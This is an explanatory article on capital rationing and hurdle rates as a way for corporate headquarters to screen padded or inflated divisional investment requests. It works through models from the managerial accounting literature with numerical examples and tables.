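# Capital Rationing and Hurdle Rates as Screens Against Overstated Divisional Requests

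## Why headquarters cannot take a division's request at face value

Capital budgeting is the process by which a company decides which long-term investments to make. In a company with several divisions, a division's managers usually find a project, estimate what it will cost and earn, and ask headquarters for the money. Headquarters decides whether to fund it, but has to rely largely on the division's own figures. Many companies respond with a hurdle rate, a minimum expected return that a project must reach before headquarters approves it, or with a fixed limit on what a division may spend. Either device can lead to capital rationing, which means refusing funds to projects that would have been profitable. Since the early 1980s, researchers in accounting and finance have argued that this apparently wasteful practice can be a sensible response to requests that headquarters has no good way of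 checking.

Suppose a division asks for 110 to build a production line that needs only 85. Both sides agree that the line will bring in 132 a year later, but headquarters does not know what it will cost to build. Lines of this kind sometimes need 110 and sometimes 85, depending on details that only people inside the division can judge.

The company's investors could earn 10 percent elsewhere at the same risk, and that return is its cost of capital. A payment of 132 in a year is therefore worth 132/1.10 = 120 today. The division has requested 110, so the project appears to have a net present value (NPV) of 10. The textbook rule is to fund every project whose NPV is positive, so headquarters approves. The division builds the line for 85, delivers the 132 as promised, and has 25 left over. The project's true NPV was 35, but headquarters receives only 10 of it.

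The leftover 25 is slack, the resources headquarters granted beyond the minimum the task required. It is also an information rent, a gain the division makes only because it knows something headquarters does not. In simple models the two amounts are the same, and *Capital Budgeting, the Hold-up Problem, and Information System Design* (Arya, Fellingham and colleagues, 2000) uses the terms interchangeably.

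Suppose that headquarters had announced a hurdle rate of 25 percent, a hurdle premium of 15 points over the cost of capital. An outlay of 110 that brings in 132 returns 20 percent, so the request fails. If the line truly needed 110, headquarters has rejected a project worth 10. If it needed only 85, the division can submit a smaller request that clears the hurdle and still keep some of the excess. Headquarters does not know which case is true, and most of the theory is about how to choose a rule without knowing.

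Headquarters can audit a division's spending, but audits catch only some of the excess. Baiman, Heinle and Saouma point out in *Multi-stage Capital Budgeting with Delayed Consumption of Slack* that an accounting system will easily find a manager who spends project money on vacations or extra pay. It has much more trouble detecting unneeded research equipment, offices, staff or consultants, because a project might well need such things. An auditor can confirm that the division bought a machine of an approved type, but would have to ask the engineers, who work for the division, whether the line could have run without it. Waiting for results does not help in this example either, because the line brings in 132 whether it cost 85 or 110.

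In the model that Arya and colleagues study, the manager values a unit of slack as much as a unit of salary, so the 25 of slack is a transfer from headquarters to the manager and destroys no value, whereas refusing a good project destroys the project's value. In practice, a lavish office is probably worth less to its occupant than it cost, so part of the slack is waste. Slack can also do some good, according to an older view that Arya and colleagues trace to the organization theorists Cyert and March, who argued in 1963 that spare resources fund experiments that a tight budget would rule out. Arya and colleagues give the chance discovery of Post-it Notes at 3M as the standard example. Headquarters should therefore not try to remove slack regardless of what is lost, and the models in this literature do not recommend that it do so.

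### Three facts about company budgets

*Capital Rationing and Organizational Slack in Capital Budgeting* (Antle and Eppen, 1985) connected slack with rationing. It starts from three "stylized facts", economists' term for broad regularities that a theory should explain. Organizations contain slack, they ration resources, giving some units less than they could profitably use, and the cut-off rate that firms state for accepting projects is often higher than the market rate of interest.

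Companies seem to give some projects too much money, which creates slack, while rationing funds to others. Either is easy to explain alone, but the combination is harder to explain, because a headquarters that is loose with money should produce only slack and a tight-fisted one only rationing. Antle and Eppen attribute both to the division's private information. They show that a headquarters doing the best it can will set a hurdle rate strictly above the cost of capital, accept some rationing as a result, and usually still leave some slack. Each refusal and each overpayment looks like a mistake in hindsight, but the rule that produced them can still have been the best one available when headquarters chose it.

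The third fact, a hurdle rate above the market rate of interest, does not by itself show that a company is turning down projects with positive NPV, because investors want compensation for risk and a risky project should therefore earn more than the market rate. The theory makes the stronger prediction that the hurdle rate exceeds the risk-adjusted cost of capital, and evidence from companies has to show this.

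Antle and Eppen adapted a model from Harris, Kriebel and Raviv (1982), *Asymmetric Information, Incentives and Intrafirm Resource Allocation*. Those three had noticed that economists had designed elaborate schemes for allocating a resource among divisions whose productivity only the division managers knew, but that nothing in the models made a manager prefer one allocation to another. Such a manager has no reason to lie, so headquarters could just ask, and the schemes were unnecessary.

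In Harris, Kriebel and Raviv's model, managers want more resources because these let a division produce the same output with less managerial effort, which they dislike. Headquarters cannot observe that effort, so it cannot tell whether good output reflects a productive division or a hard-working manager. Under their solution, each division picks a price from a schedule of internal prices and receives resources accordingly, and the cost of those resources is deducted from the manager's pay.

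Antle and Eppen changed the manager's stake to whatever funds are left after investing in the project. Their manager knows the project's true rate of return and exactly how much went into it, while headquarters knows only how likely each possible return is. According to the summary in Duke University's *Author Index of Reviewed Capital Budgeting Articles*, auditing the remainder is costly for top management. This version became the standard one. By 1997, enough later models had built on it for Antle and Fellingham to publish a selective review, *Models of Capital Investments with Private Information and Incentives*, covering models that varied the number of periods, people and projects. Rajan and Reichelstein (2004), in *A Perspective on "Asymmetric Information, Incentives and Intrafirm Resource Allocation"*, traced several strands of research in managerial accounting back to the 1982 paper.

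### Padding the cost and inflating the return

The manager in the example wants money left over. Since everyone agrees on the 132, asking for 110 means claiming that the line returns 20 percent when it returns 55. Baiman and colleagues note that in the Antle-Eppen setting, a manager who can consume whatever the project does not use always has an incentive to understate its return. This deception is slightly odd, because the manager gets more money for the project by making it look worse. The manager can only go so far, since a project that looks too poor gets nothing.

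Other managers want to control more resources whatever those resources earn, which economists call empire building. Suppose the division could build a smaller line for 85 that brings in 112, and that spending another 25 would bring in only 20 more. The full-sized line still costs 110, brings in 132 and has an NPV of 10, but the last 25 loses money, and the smaller line alone would have an NPV of about 17. An empire builder asks for the larger line and insists that the smaller one would not be viable. The manager may instead overstate the return directly, forecasting 132 for a project that will bring in 115. In both cases the whole 110 goes into the line and nobody pockets any of it.

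Headquarters sees the same request from both managers, an outlay of 110 that returns 132, but the two call for different remedies. If headquarters raises the hurdle rate to 25 percent, the manager who padded the cost has to cut the request to just under 106 to get any money, while the empire builder can raise the forecast to 140. A required return on *forecast* earnings does little to restrain a manager who is free to write the forecast, so headquarters needs something else, such as a limit on the amount, a charge that the manager feels, or an independent check of the numbers. A review after the fact won't catch the padding, because a padded project performs exactly as promised. Actual earnings eventually expose an inflated forecast, although for a long project that may happen after the manager has moved on.

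Slack and empire building can overlap. A manager who pads a budget to hire unnecessary staff gains both, and Baiman and colleagues do use "empire building" for purchases of that kind. The choice of remedy depends on whether the manager makes the project look worse or better than it is. Some managers inflate forecasts only because they are sincerely too optimistic about their own projects, and penalties for lying will not correct an error that the manager does not know about.

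*The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms* (Hoang, Gatzer and Ruckes, 2024) reports a 2010 survey of chief financial officers at diversified companies in Western Europe, which drew 115 complete replies. About 71 percent agreed that divisional managers know more about their businesses than headquarters does. The share was 80 percent in companies with unrelated lines of business and 64 percent in those with related lines, as one would expect if distance from the business is the problem. Managers' better information does no harm if they want what headquarters wants, so the researchers also asked about aims. Some 56 percent said their divisional managers prefer running large divisions with more capital to small ones with less, and the same share said managers try to influence how headquarters allocates capital. This lobbying was more common where the preference for size was stronger.

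Only 11 percent of respondents thought that divisional managers would work harder if they ran their divisions as independent companies. This is some evidence against Harris, Kriebel and Raviv's assumption that managers request extra resources to save themselves trouble, though the survey question was not quite the same. None of the five statements about motives described a manager who pads a cost estimate and keeps the difference. The survey is therefore fairly direct evidence for the empire-building story but little evidence for or against the slack story, which has the more developed theory. The respondents all work at headquarters, and division managers might describe the same budget meetings differently.

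### Rationing that a firm chooses

A company may turn down good projects because it cannot raise the money, for example when banks will not lend to it or investors will not buy its shares. Textbooks call this hard rationing. They call it soft rationing when management limits the investment budget even though outside funds are available. *Capital rationing definition*, from AccountingTools, defines both terms. A division manager may not notice the difference, since the request is refused in both cases.

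Capital rationing is a screening device only when headquarters chooses it. A company that can raise 200 and has good projects costing 300 must refuse some of them, however honest its divisions are, but would fund them all if it could raise the money. A company that uses rationing as a screen refuses requests it could afford, because a policy of approving them would encourage divisions to pad their other requests. Forced scarcity may also discourage padding, but headquarters did not set the limit for that purpose and has no reason to keep it once the scarcity ends.

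A company that cannot raise more capital can have reason to set its hurdle rate above its cost of capital even when its divisions report honestly. If funding one project means giving up another that would have earned 18 percent, 18 percent is the sensible minimum, whatever the company's investors could earn elsewhere. A high hurdle rate is therefore poor evidence that headquarters is screening for overstated requests until we know whether the company could have raised more capital.

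Many companies that ration capital to their divisions could apparently raise more. Taggart (1983), in *Capital Allocation in Mult-Division Firms*, observed that companies commonly ration funds to their divisions even when the capital market is not rationing the company. Gitman and Forrester surveyed large American companies in 1976 and received 103 replies. According to Duke University's summary, about half of the companies allocated a fixed budget competitively, and 69 percent of those that rationed reported borrowing limits imposed by their own management. In the survey by Hoang and colleagues, 70 percent of companies did not consider themselves short of capital in normal markets.

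But management may choose a limit for reasons other than screening requests. The managers in the 1976 survey may simply have disliked debt. Another reason, from Taggart, is that even honest division managers may not see how their investments affect the rest of the firm. If the company can absorb only so much growth at once, each division's expansion makes the others' less profitable, and a fixed budget handles that better than a price for capital would. Taggart favors a price, which in practice means a hurdle rate, when division managers hold valuable information that is hard to pass on to headquarters. Zhang (1997), in *Moral Hazard in Corporate Investment and the Disciplinary Role of Voluntary Capital Rationing*, explains self-imposed limits as a way to control managers who would otherwise shirk, which is closer to screening but still a different problem from a padded request.

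A hurdle premium may not be aimed at the division. *How Do Firms Actually Use Hurdle Rates?* (Rice Business) describes research by Barry, Carlin, Crane and Graham (2026) on companies that use a high hurdle to bargain with outsiders. A manager buying land for a factory can tell the seller that the project will not clear the company's required return unless the price comes down. On this account, the premium puts pressure on the seller, and the division's estimate could be honest.

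## How a raised hurdle rate limits padded cost requests

The production line in the opening example is worth 120 today and costs either 110 or 85 to build. Suppose headquarters thinks the two costs are equally likely. If it offers 110, the division always builds the line and headquarters keeps 10. If it offers 85 and refuses to go higher, the division has to decline when the cost is 110. Headquarters keeps 35 when the cost is 85, for an average of 17.5 across both cases. The lower offer is therefore better for headquarters, even though it gives up a gain of 10 half the time. If the chance that 85 is enough falls below about 29 percent, offering 110 is better.

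With two possible costs, headquarters ends up with either slack or refusals, but not both. Antle and Eppen set out to explain why companies have both. Explaining this requires at least three possible costs, so that a budget in the middle is too small for some projects and more than enough for others. *Capital Rationing and Organizational Slack in Capital Budgeting* reaches the result by linear programming, a method for finding the best plan that satisfies linear constraints.

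The logic is easier to follow in a simplified version where the cost can take any value within a range. In the original, as Baiman and colleagues note, only the manager knows the project's rate of return. In the simplified version, everyone knows what the project is worth, but only the manager knows its cost. This difference matters little, because padding a project's cost also makes its return look lower.

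### One budget for every funded project

Let R be the present value of the project's cash inflows and c its minimum cost. Spending more than c adds nothing to R. The manager knows c, but headquarters knows only its possible values and how likely each is. The manager draws a fixed salary and keeps any funds the project does not use, but gets nothing beyond the salary if the project does not go ahead. Headquarters announces how it will respond to each possible request and then does so.

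Headquarters would like to pay each division only what its project costs. Suppose it grants 85 to managers who report a low cost and 100 to those who report a high one. A manager whose project costs 80 would keep 5 by telling the truth and 20 by claiming a high cost. Every manager prefers the larger budget, so all of them report a high cost and headquarters always grants 100. However many budgets headquarters offers, it must grant the same amount for every report it is certain to fund.

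Headquarters therefore chooses only one number, a budget b. A division accepts the money and goes ahead if its project costs b or less, and cannot go ahead otherwise. Baiman and colleagues derive this rule for a finite list of evenly spaced, equally likely costs, where the budget equals the highest cost that headquarters is willing to fund.

Headquarters can apply a cost ceiling, b, in two ways. It can announce the ceiling and pay whatever a division requests up to that amount, in which case every division whose project costs b or less requests exactly b. Or it can ask for the true cost and grant b to every division that reports b or less. Managers then have no reason to lie, since the report does not change the amount they receive. Divisions receive the same funding under both methods but report different costs, so a company whose requests all fall just under the limit may be no worse at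 controlling slack than one whose managers report honestly.

A ceiling on a project's outlay is also a hurdle rate. If everyone agrees the project is worth R, refusing to spend more than b on it is the same as requiring it to be worth at least R/b per unit spent.

Antle, Bogetoft and Stark (1999) show in *Selection from Many Investments with Managerial Private Information* that when a company must choose one of several alternative projects, headquarters should set a separate target cost for each. It chooses the project whose reported cost is lowest relative to its target and funds it at the full target cost. The manager's reported cost still determines whether a project is chosen, but not how much funding it receives. Because the targets differ, headquarters may pass over the project with the highest NPV.

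### Choosing the cutoff

F(b) is the probability that the project costs b or less, and f(b) is the density of costs at b, which measures how concentrated possible project costs are around the cutoff. Headquarters keeps R − b whenever it funds the project, so it keeps (R − b)F(b) on average.

Consider what happens if it raises the budget slightly. Some projects that were just too expensive now go ahead. Their number is proportional to f(b), and headquarters keeps R − b on each. But it also pays the extra money on all the projects that it would have funded anyway, whose number is proportional to F(b), and there the increase buys nothing. Headquarters should keep raising the budget until the gain and the cost are equal, (R − b)f(b) = F(b), or

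R − b = F(b)/f(b).

The left side is what headquarters keeps from one more project. The right side is the extra slack it pays on all the others to win that one. If most possible costs lie well below the cutoff and few lie near it, the right side is large, and headquarters should hold the budget down.

The right side is positive whenever headquarters funds anything, so b must be less than R. A project that costs between b and R has a positive NPV but gets no funding. This is Antle and Eppen's result that the best hurdle rate is strictly above the cost of capital.

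To put numbers on it, let R be 110 and let every cost between 80 and 120 be equally likely. Set the cost of capital at zero, which makes the hurdle rate and the hurdle premium the same number. If headquarters knew the cost, it would fund every project up to 110. Since it does not, it looks for the b that solves 110 − b = b − 80, which is 95. The required return is 110/95 − 1, or 15.8 percent above the cost of capital. (If capital cost 10 percent and the project took a year, the hurdle rate would be 27.4 percent and the premium 17.4 points.)

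The table gives the average result for several budgets. With full information, the project would produce an average surplus of 11.25, counting cases where it is not worth doing as zero. Each row divides that surplus into three parts.

| Budget | Chance of funding | Headquarters keeps | Slack | Lost on refused projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 75% | 0 | 11.25 | 0 |
| 105 | 62.5% | 3.125 | 7.8125 | 0.3125 |
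| 100 | 50% | 5 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 95 | 37.5% | 5.625 | 2.8125 | 2.8125 |
| 90 | 25% | 5 | 1.25 | 5 |

The top row shows the textbook rule of funding every request that shows no loss. Under this rule, every division asks for 110, and headquarters earns nothing on any project it approves. At 95, headquarters keeps half of the possible surplus, and the other half divides equally between slack and refused projects.

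Near the best budget of 95, the gains and losses from a small change almost cancel. Raising the budget from 95 to 96 adds the projects that cost between 95 and 96, which turn up one time in forty and leave headquarters 14 each, for an average gain of 0.35. It also adds 1 to the budget of every project that costs less than 95, for an average loss of 0.375. Headquarters keeps 5 at a budget of either 90 or 100, so it loses the same amount by setting the budget five too high or five too low. But the company and the manager together keep 10 of the 11.25 at a budget of 100 and only 6.25 at 90. If the budget is below 95, raising it towards 95 benefits both headquarters and the manager, so a headquarters that is unsure of the cost range has some reason to set the budget somewhat high.

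Headquarters cannot improve on the best fixed budget by making approval uncertain. If headquarters promised 100 for certain to a division that asked for 100, and gave a division that asked for 105 only an even chance of approval, managers whose projects cost less than 95 would ask for 100, and those with costs between 95 and 105 would ask for 105. This separates the cheap projects from the expensive ones, but headquarters keeps only 4.375 on average. It would keep the same amount by tossing a coin between a fixed budget of 95 and a fixed budget of 105, and the average of the two cannot exceed what the better one yields. The same is true of every menu of this kind, because each is equivalent to an average of fixed budgets.

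### Why the refusals fall on marginal projects

In the example, headquarters refuses half of the projects that are worth doing but loses only a quarter of their value. The funded projects have NPVs between 15 and 30, and the refused ones between 0 and 15.

Dutta and Reichelstein (2000), in *Controlling Investment Decisions*, derive the same pattern in a richer setting. The manager in their model knows how profitable the project is and also works to produce the division's ordinary earnings, but headquarters sees only the total cash flow. A manager whose project is better than reported can reach the promised cash flow with less work, so the information rent is saved effort rather than diverted cash.

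In their model, headquarters should accept the project only if its "virtual" NPV is positive, meaning the actual NPV minus the rent that accepting such projects adds to the manager's expected gain. The idea comes from earlier work on auctions and regulated monopolies. In the cost example, headquarters treats a project that costs c as if it cost c + F(c)/f(c), which here is 2c − 80. A project that costs 80 counts as 80, one that costs 90 as 100, and one that costs 95 as 110, the most headquarters will accept.

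The adjustment is zero for the cheapest possible project, which costs 80, because no manager has a lower cost to hide. It rises with cost because agreeing to fund a project at 105, for example, lets every manager with a lower cost claim 105 too. Dutta and Reichelstein's cutoff has the same form, except that their formula uses the probability of a project better than the marginal one, 1 − F, because profitability rises with their hidden variable but falls with cost. They also multiply the rent by a factor for how much effort a unit of hidden profitability saves the manager. In the simple version that factor is one, since each unit of cost saved is a unit left over.

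### When rationing shrinks or disappears

Suppose headquarters learns that the project cannot cost less than 100, perhaps because a supplier publishes the price of the main machine. With costs between 100 and 120, the best budget rises to 105 and the required return falls to 4.8 percent. Headquarters still refuses half of the worthwhile projects, but the possible surplus is now only 2.5, and refusals and slack each reduce it by 0.625.

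The narrower range helps because managers have less room to exaggerate. Antle, Bogetoft and Stark, in *Information Systems, Incentives and the Timing of Investment*, study signals about cost that both the owner and the manager can see. Even a crude signal helps in the original example. If a benchmark reveals whether the cost is above or below 100, headquarters still offers 95 when it is below, but can offer 105 when it is above, because no manager with a cost of 80 can collect the higher amount. Headquarters then keeps 6.25 on average, up from 5.625. Losses on refused projects fall from 2.8125 to 1.875, and slack rises slightly, to 3.125, because some projects that were refused before are now funded at more than their cost. Better information can therefore benefit headquarters even when it gives a division more slack.

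Headquarters also refuses less often when the project is more valuable. At R = 130, everyone knows the project is profitable even at the highest possible cost of 120. The best budget is still 105, so headquarters turns the project down 37.5 percent of the time. With that budget it keeps 15.6 on average, compared with 10 if it funded the project at every possible cost. Arya and colleagues build their model on the same kind of project, where revenue exceeds even the highest cost.

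No project is refused once R reaches 160. The best budget is then 120, which covers every possible cost, so the entire loss is slack, averaging 20. When all costs are equally likely, rationing ends once the project's NPV at the highest cost is at least the width of the cost range, here 40. With other distributions, it ends once R minus the highest cost is at least 1/f at that cost, provided the formula has a single solution.

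The size of the premium alone is a poor guide to how much investment a company is giving up. Across these cases, the hurdle rate rises from 15.8 percent at R = 110 to 23.8 percent at 130 and 33.3 percent at 160, while refusals fall to zero. At 160, headquarters still needs the limit, because without one every division would ask for 160, but every project clears it. In the case with costs between 100 and 120, a premium of under 5 percent goes with refusing half of the good projects.

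### What the result depends on

The losses fall on marginal projects because every version of the project is worth the same R. Suppose instead that costlier versions are also worth more, so that the NPV is 20 whatever the cost, and that headquarters discovers the value too late to recover any slack. With costs between 80 and 120, the best budget is 100. Headquarters then refuses half of the projects, even though they are just as good as the ones it funds, so it is no longer true that only weak projects suffer. This version may be closer to the truth for a company whose expensive proposals tend to be its ambitious ones. Uncertainty about R causes no such problem if the manager knows no more about it than headquarters does, because both can use its expected value.

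In the simple version, the manager also receives nothing beyond the salary and the slack. Arya and colleagues fix the salary to isolate the effect of slack. They do not claim that real contracts lack bonuses, and they note that employees sometimes prefer a mix of perquisites and pay, for instance because of tax. If a manager values a unit of slack as much as a unit of pay, the restriction costs headquarters nothing, because paying the manager to give up the slack would cost as much as the slack itself.

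Matters change when slack is worth less than cash. In Dutta and Fan, in *Incentives for Innovation and Delegated versus Centralized Capital Budgeting*, the manager would accept less than a dollar of pay for giving up a dollar of perquisites. Suppose the rate is 50 cents. Headquarters can then offer a bonus of 50 cents for every dollar by which a request falls below the limit, and grant just the amount requested. A manager whose project costs 80 loses nothing by saying so. The best limit rises from 95 to 100, headquarters keeps 7.5 where it kept 5.625, and losses on refused projects fall to 1.25. The hurdle comes down because it is now cheaper to persuade managers to report low costs. It reaches the cost of capital only if managers place no value on slack at all. (If slack did active harm, headquarters would have a reason to set the limit lower.)

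It would work even better for the manager to pay headquarters, if the manager would agree to this before learning the cost. Under a budget of 110, the manager can expect slack worth 11.25 on average. Headquarters could cut the salary by that amount, fund every worthwhile project and keep the entire surplus. But one time in four the project costs more than 110, leaving the manager with the lower salary and no slack. Dutta and Reichelstein rule out this arrangement by assuming that the manager knows the project's profitability when signing the contract, or can quit after learning it. That seems right for most division managers, who usually know a good deal about their projects before anyone discusses terms. Still, rationing is needed partly because the manager is free to walk away, and partly because the manager has private information.

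The model has no audit. Dutta and Fan let headquarters investigate the project before deciding, which reveals its true return with some probability. If the investigation succeeds, headquarters funds the project if its NPV is positive and leaves the manager no rent. If it fails, headquarters uses a hurdle rate above the cost of capital. In the example, a free investigation that succeeded half the time would raise what headquarters keeps to about 8.4 and halve both slack and refusals. The limit would stay at 95 when the investigation failed.

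The simple model also treats the decision as now or never. Antle, Bogetoft and Stark (2001), in *Incentive Problems and Investment Timing Options*, let the company wait one period, after which the cost will be different. The option should make headquarters pickier today, since a cheaper opportunity may come along. A manager who goes ahead now also gives up the chance of slack later, and headquarters has to pay for that as well. This gives headquarters a reason to lower next period's target, because the less slack managers can expect then, the less it must pay them to go ahead now. In the example, with a fresh cost next period and no discounting, the cutoffs are about 91 now and 92.5 later, both below 95. Without private information they would be 98.75 and 110.

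Waiting has the opposite implication when costs persist. *Procurement with Asymmetric Information About Fixed and Variable Costs* considers an owner who buys from the same agent in two periods, with the agent's costs carrying over from the first to the second. The paper finds rationing "extra costly" in this setting because an agent whom the owner turns away in the first period might have been worth buying from in the second.

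*Project Evaluation and Control in Decentralized Firms* analyses projects whose value depends on the manager's effort as well as on the money spent. If effort and capital are substitutes, so that more of one makes the other less useful, the best policy still involves some rationing, but if they are complements, rationing is only one possible outcome. The Antle-Eppen result therefore holds where the manager knows more about a project's cost or return and gains from whatever money is left over. It does not establish that better-informed managers should get less money in general.

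### Efficient beforehand, wasteful afterwards

Headquarters does not know the cost when it announces the limit of 95, and no other rule would leave it better off on average. Once the cost is known, the rule looks wrong three times in four. If the project costs 90, headquarters has paid 5 too much. If it costs 100, the project is not built, even though it is worth 10 more than its cost. The refusal still looks right only when the cost is above 110. Antle and Eppen describe such a rule as efficient *ex ante*, before the facts are known, and inefficient *ex post*, after they are known.

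The rule would fail if headquarters corrected the mistakes one at a time. A division that turns down 95 has revealed that its project costs more, which tempts headquarters to make a second offer. If headquarters believes the refusal, every cost between 95 and 120 is still equally likely, and the best second offer is 102.5. But a manager whose project costs 90 can anticipate the second offer. If that manager loses little by waiting, he or she also turns down the 95, and headquarters pays 102.5 for projects it could have had for 95. The refusals limit padding only if managers expect headquarters to leave the good projects undone.

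Companies may not be able to promise to keep to a high hurdle rate. *Moral Hazard in Corporate Investment* points out that such a rate needs some mechanism to stop the company from expanding its investment later. Arya and colleagues think a manager may know that headquarters will ration funds without having seen a rule for how. They doubt that a company would spell out, when it hires a manager, how it will allocate resources at every future date.

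## Spending limits and capital charges for managers who want larger divisions

A higher hurdle rate does not restrain a manager who wants a larger division, because the manager can raise the forecast to match. Headquarters has to either ensure that a false forecast leaves the manager worse off or decide without relying on the forecast.

A higher hurdle can still be useful when forecasters are honest. Rasmusen (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*, considers a boss whose staff report what they measure, but measure with error. An unusually high estimate is probably due in part to a lucky error, so the boss should discount it. In one of Rasmusen's cases, the company's current policy is worth 100, the average new idea is worth 90, and the errors vary as widely as the ideas' true values. A new idea then has to measure 110 before its expected value reaches 100.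 The higher threshold works here because the staff do not adjust their reports to it, whereas a manager who badly wanted the project would inflate the estimate by another 10 to meet it.

### A limit on scale

Headquarters can ignore the forecast and limit the division's size. Let s be the best scale for the company, measured from 0 to 1. Only the manager knows s, and headquarters thinks every value is equally likely. The manager wants a scale of s + 0.2. Headquarters loses the square of the distance between the actual scale and s, so a division that is too large is as bad as one that is too small by the same amount, and doubling the error quadruples the loss.

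With no limit, every manager takes s + 0.2 and the loss is always 0.04. Headquarters could instead give every division 0.5, the average of the ideal scales. That stops managers from overreaching but ignores everything they know, and the average loss rises to 1/12, or about 0.0833. In this example, ignoring the managers' knowledge causes a larger loss than accepting their bias.

A spending limit L keeps some of the knowledge. Managers whose ideal scale is below L − 0.2 take s + 0.2, as before, and everyone else takes L. The average loss is

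0.04(L − 0.2) + [0.2³ + (1 − L)³]/3,

where the first term comes from the managers below the limit and the second from those at it. A small increase in L changes the loss at the rate 0.04 − (1 − L)², which is zero at L = 0.8.

| Rule | Average scale | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.70 | 0.0400 |
| Limit of 0.9 | 0.655 | 0.0310 |
| Limit of 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.0293 |
| Limit of 0.7 | 0.575 | 0.0317 |
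| Fixed grant of 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.0833 |

The best limit equals the average ideal scale of the divisions that hit it. With a limit of 0.8, the divisions that hit it have ideal scales from 0.6 to 1, which average 0.8. Headquarters can use this rule as a rough check on a limit it has already set. If most of the divisions at the limit turn out to have ideal scales below it, the limit is too high.

Divisions with ideal scales below 0.6 still get 0.2 too much. Those between 0.6 and 0.8 also get too much, but by less, and those above 0.8 get too little. The average scale is 0.62 when it should be 0.5, so the company overinvests overall even under the best limit. The limit also underfunds the divisions with the most room to grow, whereas in the simple model with padded costs, headquarters funded the best projects and refused the marginal ones.

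The more managers overreach, the lower the limit should be. In this example, the limit equals 1 minus the bias until the bias reaches 0.5. The limit is then 0.5 and every division hits it, so headquarters again gives every division the same amount. Headquarters cannot do better by deducting 0.2 from each request, because managers who expect the deduction will ask for 0.2 more.

Economists call this the problem of optimal delegation. Bengt Holmström posed it in the late 1970s, in work that includes *On The Theory of Delegation*, and Melumad and Shibano developed it in 1991. In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) study an informed but biased agent whose principal cannot commit to payments that depend on the decision and can only choose which decisions to permit. They show that the best permitted set is an unbroken interval if the two parties' preferences are close enough. For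 an agent who always wants more, this interval is typically a cap.

A cap is not always the best rule, however. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) gives an example that fits a company whose plants come in two sizes. The right scale is either 0.4 or 0.9, with equal probability, and the manager wants 0.1 more. If headquarters permits only 0.4 and 0.9, a manager who should have 0.4 wants 0.5 but chooses 0.4, which is much closer to 0.5 than 0.9 is. A manager who should have 0.9 wants 1.0 and chooses 0.9, so headquarters loses nothing. The best cap, 0.9, lets the first manager take 0.5, for an average loss of 0.005. The cap still does worse if the possible scales vary slightly around the two values. Headquarters therefore needs some idea of how the right scale varies across divisions before it can tell whether to use a simple cap.

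Jia's main result is that a headquarters that knows only the average of the scales managers would choose for themselves should draw the cap at random and then announce it, if it wants to minimize its loss under the worst possible pattern of needs. Any fixed cap does badly under some pattern, and randomizing hedges against all of them. The gain can be small. If managers' preferred scales lie between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.5, and headquarters always wants 0.2 less, the worst-case loss under Jia's formulas is 0.04 for the best fixed cap and about 0.037 for the random one. Once headquarters knows the pattern, a random cap cannot beat the best fixed cap. All of Jia's results assume a constant bias, which Jia acknowledges is restrictive. If managers of large divisions overreach by more than managers of small ones, a single ceiling may not be enough.

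### Deciding case by case

If headquarters hears each request and then grants the scale it thinks best, the average loss in the example is 0.061, more than twice the loss under the best limit and about 50% more than the loss with no limit. A manager who knows that headquarters will act on the report has a reason to exaggerate, so headquarters discounts it. The most that the manager can credibly convey is whether s is above or below 0.1, and headquarters then grants 0.55 or 0.05, the averages of the two ranges. When s is exactly 0.1, the manager wants 0.3, which is equally far from both grants. Managers with a lower s therefore prefer the small grant, and those with a higher s prefer the large one.

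Whether letting managers choose freely is better than deciding case by case depends on the size of their bias. If managers want 0.3 too much, the loss is 0.09 when they choose freely and 0.083 under case-by-case decisions, because their reports are uninformative at that bias. The best spending limit, now 0.7, is still better than both, with a loss of 0.054.

Marino and Matsusaka (2005), in *Decision Processes, Agency Problems, and Information*, find a similar tension in comparing common budgeting procedures. If the company delegates part of the decision to the manager, it approves too many projects. If headquarters keeps the right to reject projects, the manager distorts information about their quality. A company that tightens its approval process should therefore expect worse information, and may mistake the less reliable forecasts for proof that it needed to tighten.

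A limit can also be useful when managers do not lie. Holmstrom and Ricart i Costa (1986), in *Managerial Incentives and Capital Management*, study managers who care about their careers. Nobody, including the manager, knows at the outset how talented the manager is, and a project's results provide some evidence. In the 1984 working paper of the same title, the manager can keep quiet about an investment opportunity but cannot misstate its returns.

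Suppose a manager's market wage is 100, and taking on a project will raise it to 120 if the project succeeds or lower it to 80 if it fails, with equal odds. A risk-averse manager will hide good projects to avoid this risk. The company can bear the risk more easily, so it promises that the wage will never fall. The manager now expects a wage of 110 with the project and 100 without it, and so wants to invest even if the company is likely to lose money. As Rasmusen summarizes the argument, a wage that cannot fall prevents excessive caution but causes overinvestment unless the company rations capital.

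Holmstrom and Ricart i Costa describe the best wage contract as an option on the value of the manager's human capital, since the manager gains from good news and is protected from bad news. They also find that rationing capital is strictly better than charging managers a price for it, presumably in part because a charge deducted from pay would give managers back some of the risk that the wage guarantee was meant to remove. In the 1984 version, the company accepts fewer investments than it would if it used its cost of capital as the hurdle rate. Their managers overinvest because they are insured, so making them share in losses, which is the remedy for managers who prefer larger divisions, would undo the insurance.

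### Charging the manager for capital

Under a limit, a manager who takes 0.7 when 0.5 would have been right suffers no consequences. Headquarters can attach a burden to the choice even if it cannot change the manager's pay. In *Delegation and Nonmonetary Incentives*, Ambrus and Egorov (2009) consider tasks, such as bureaucratic paperwork, that a manager must complete to take certain actions. They assume these tasks are pure waste. In the example above, if managers dislike being 0.2 away from their preferred scale as much as headquarters dislikes being 0.2 away from its own, paperwork with a burden of 0.4 per unit of scale would make every manager choose s exactly.

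But the paperwork would cost managers 0.2 on average, nearly seven times the loss it is meant to remove, and headquarters would have to pay them more to put up with it. Ambrus and Egorov show that the best arrangement can still include some such waste. A deduction from pay discourages large requests in the same way, and the company keeps the money.

Companies can make such a deduction by basing pay on residual income, which is a division's profit minus a charge for the capital it uses. The manager who forecast 132 for a production line costing 110 will really bring in 115, a profit of 5. At a cost of capital of 10 percent, the charge is 11, so residual income is −6. A manager with a 5 percent share of residual income loses 0.3 by building the line, whatever the forecast was. Arya, Baldenius and Glover (1999) note in *Residual Income, Depreciation, and Empire Building* that under such pay,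 it makes no difference whether the manager decides alone or proposes projects for headquarters to approve. The manager can write a forecast that wins approval for any project, but will only want to do so for those that look worthwhile after the charge.

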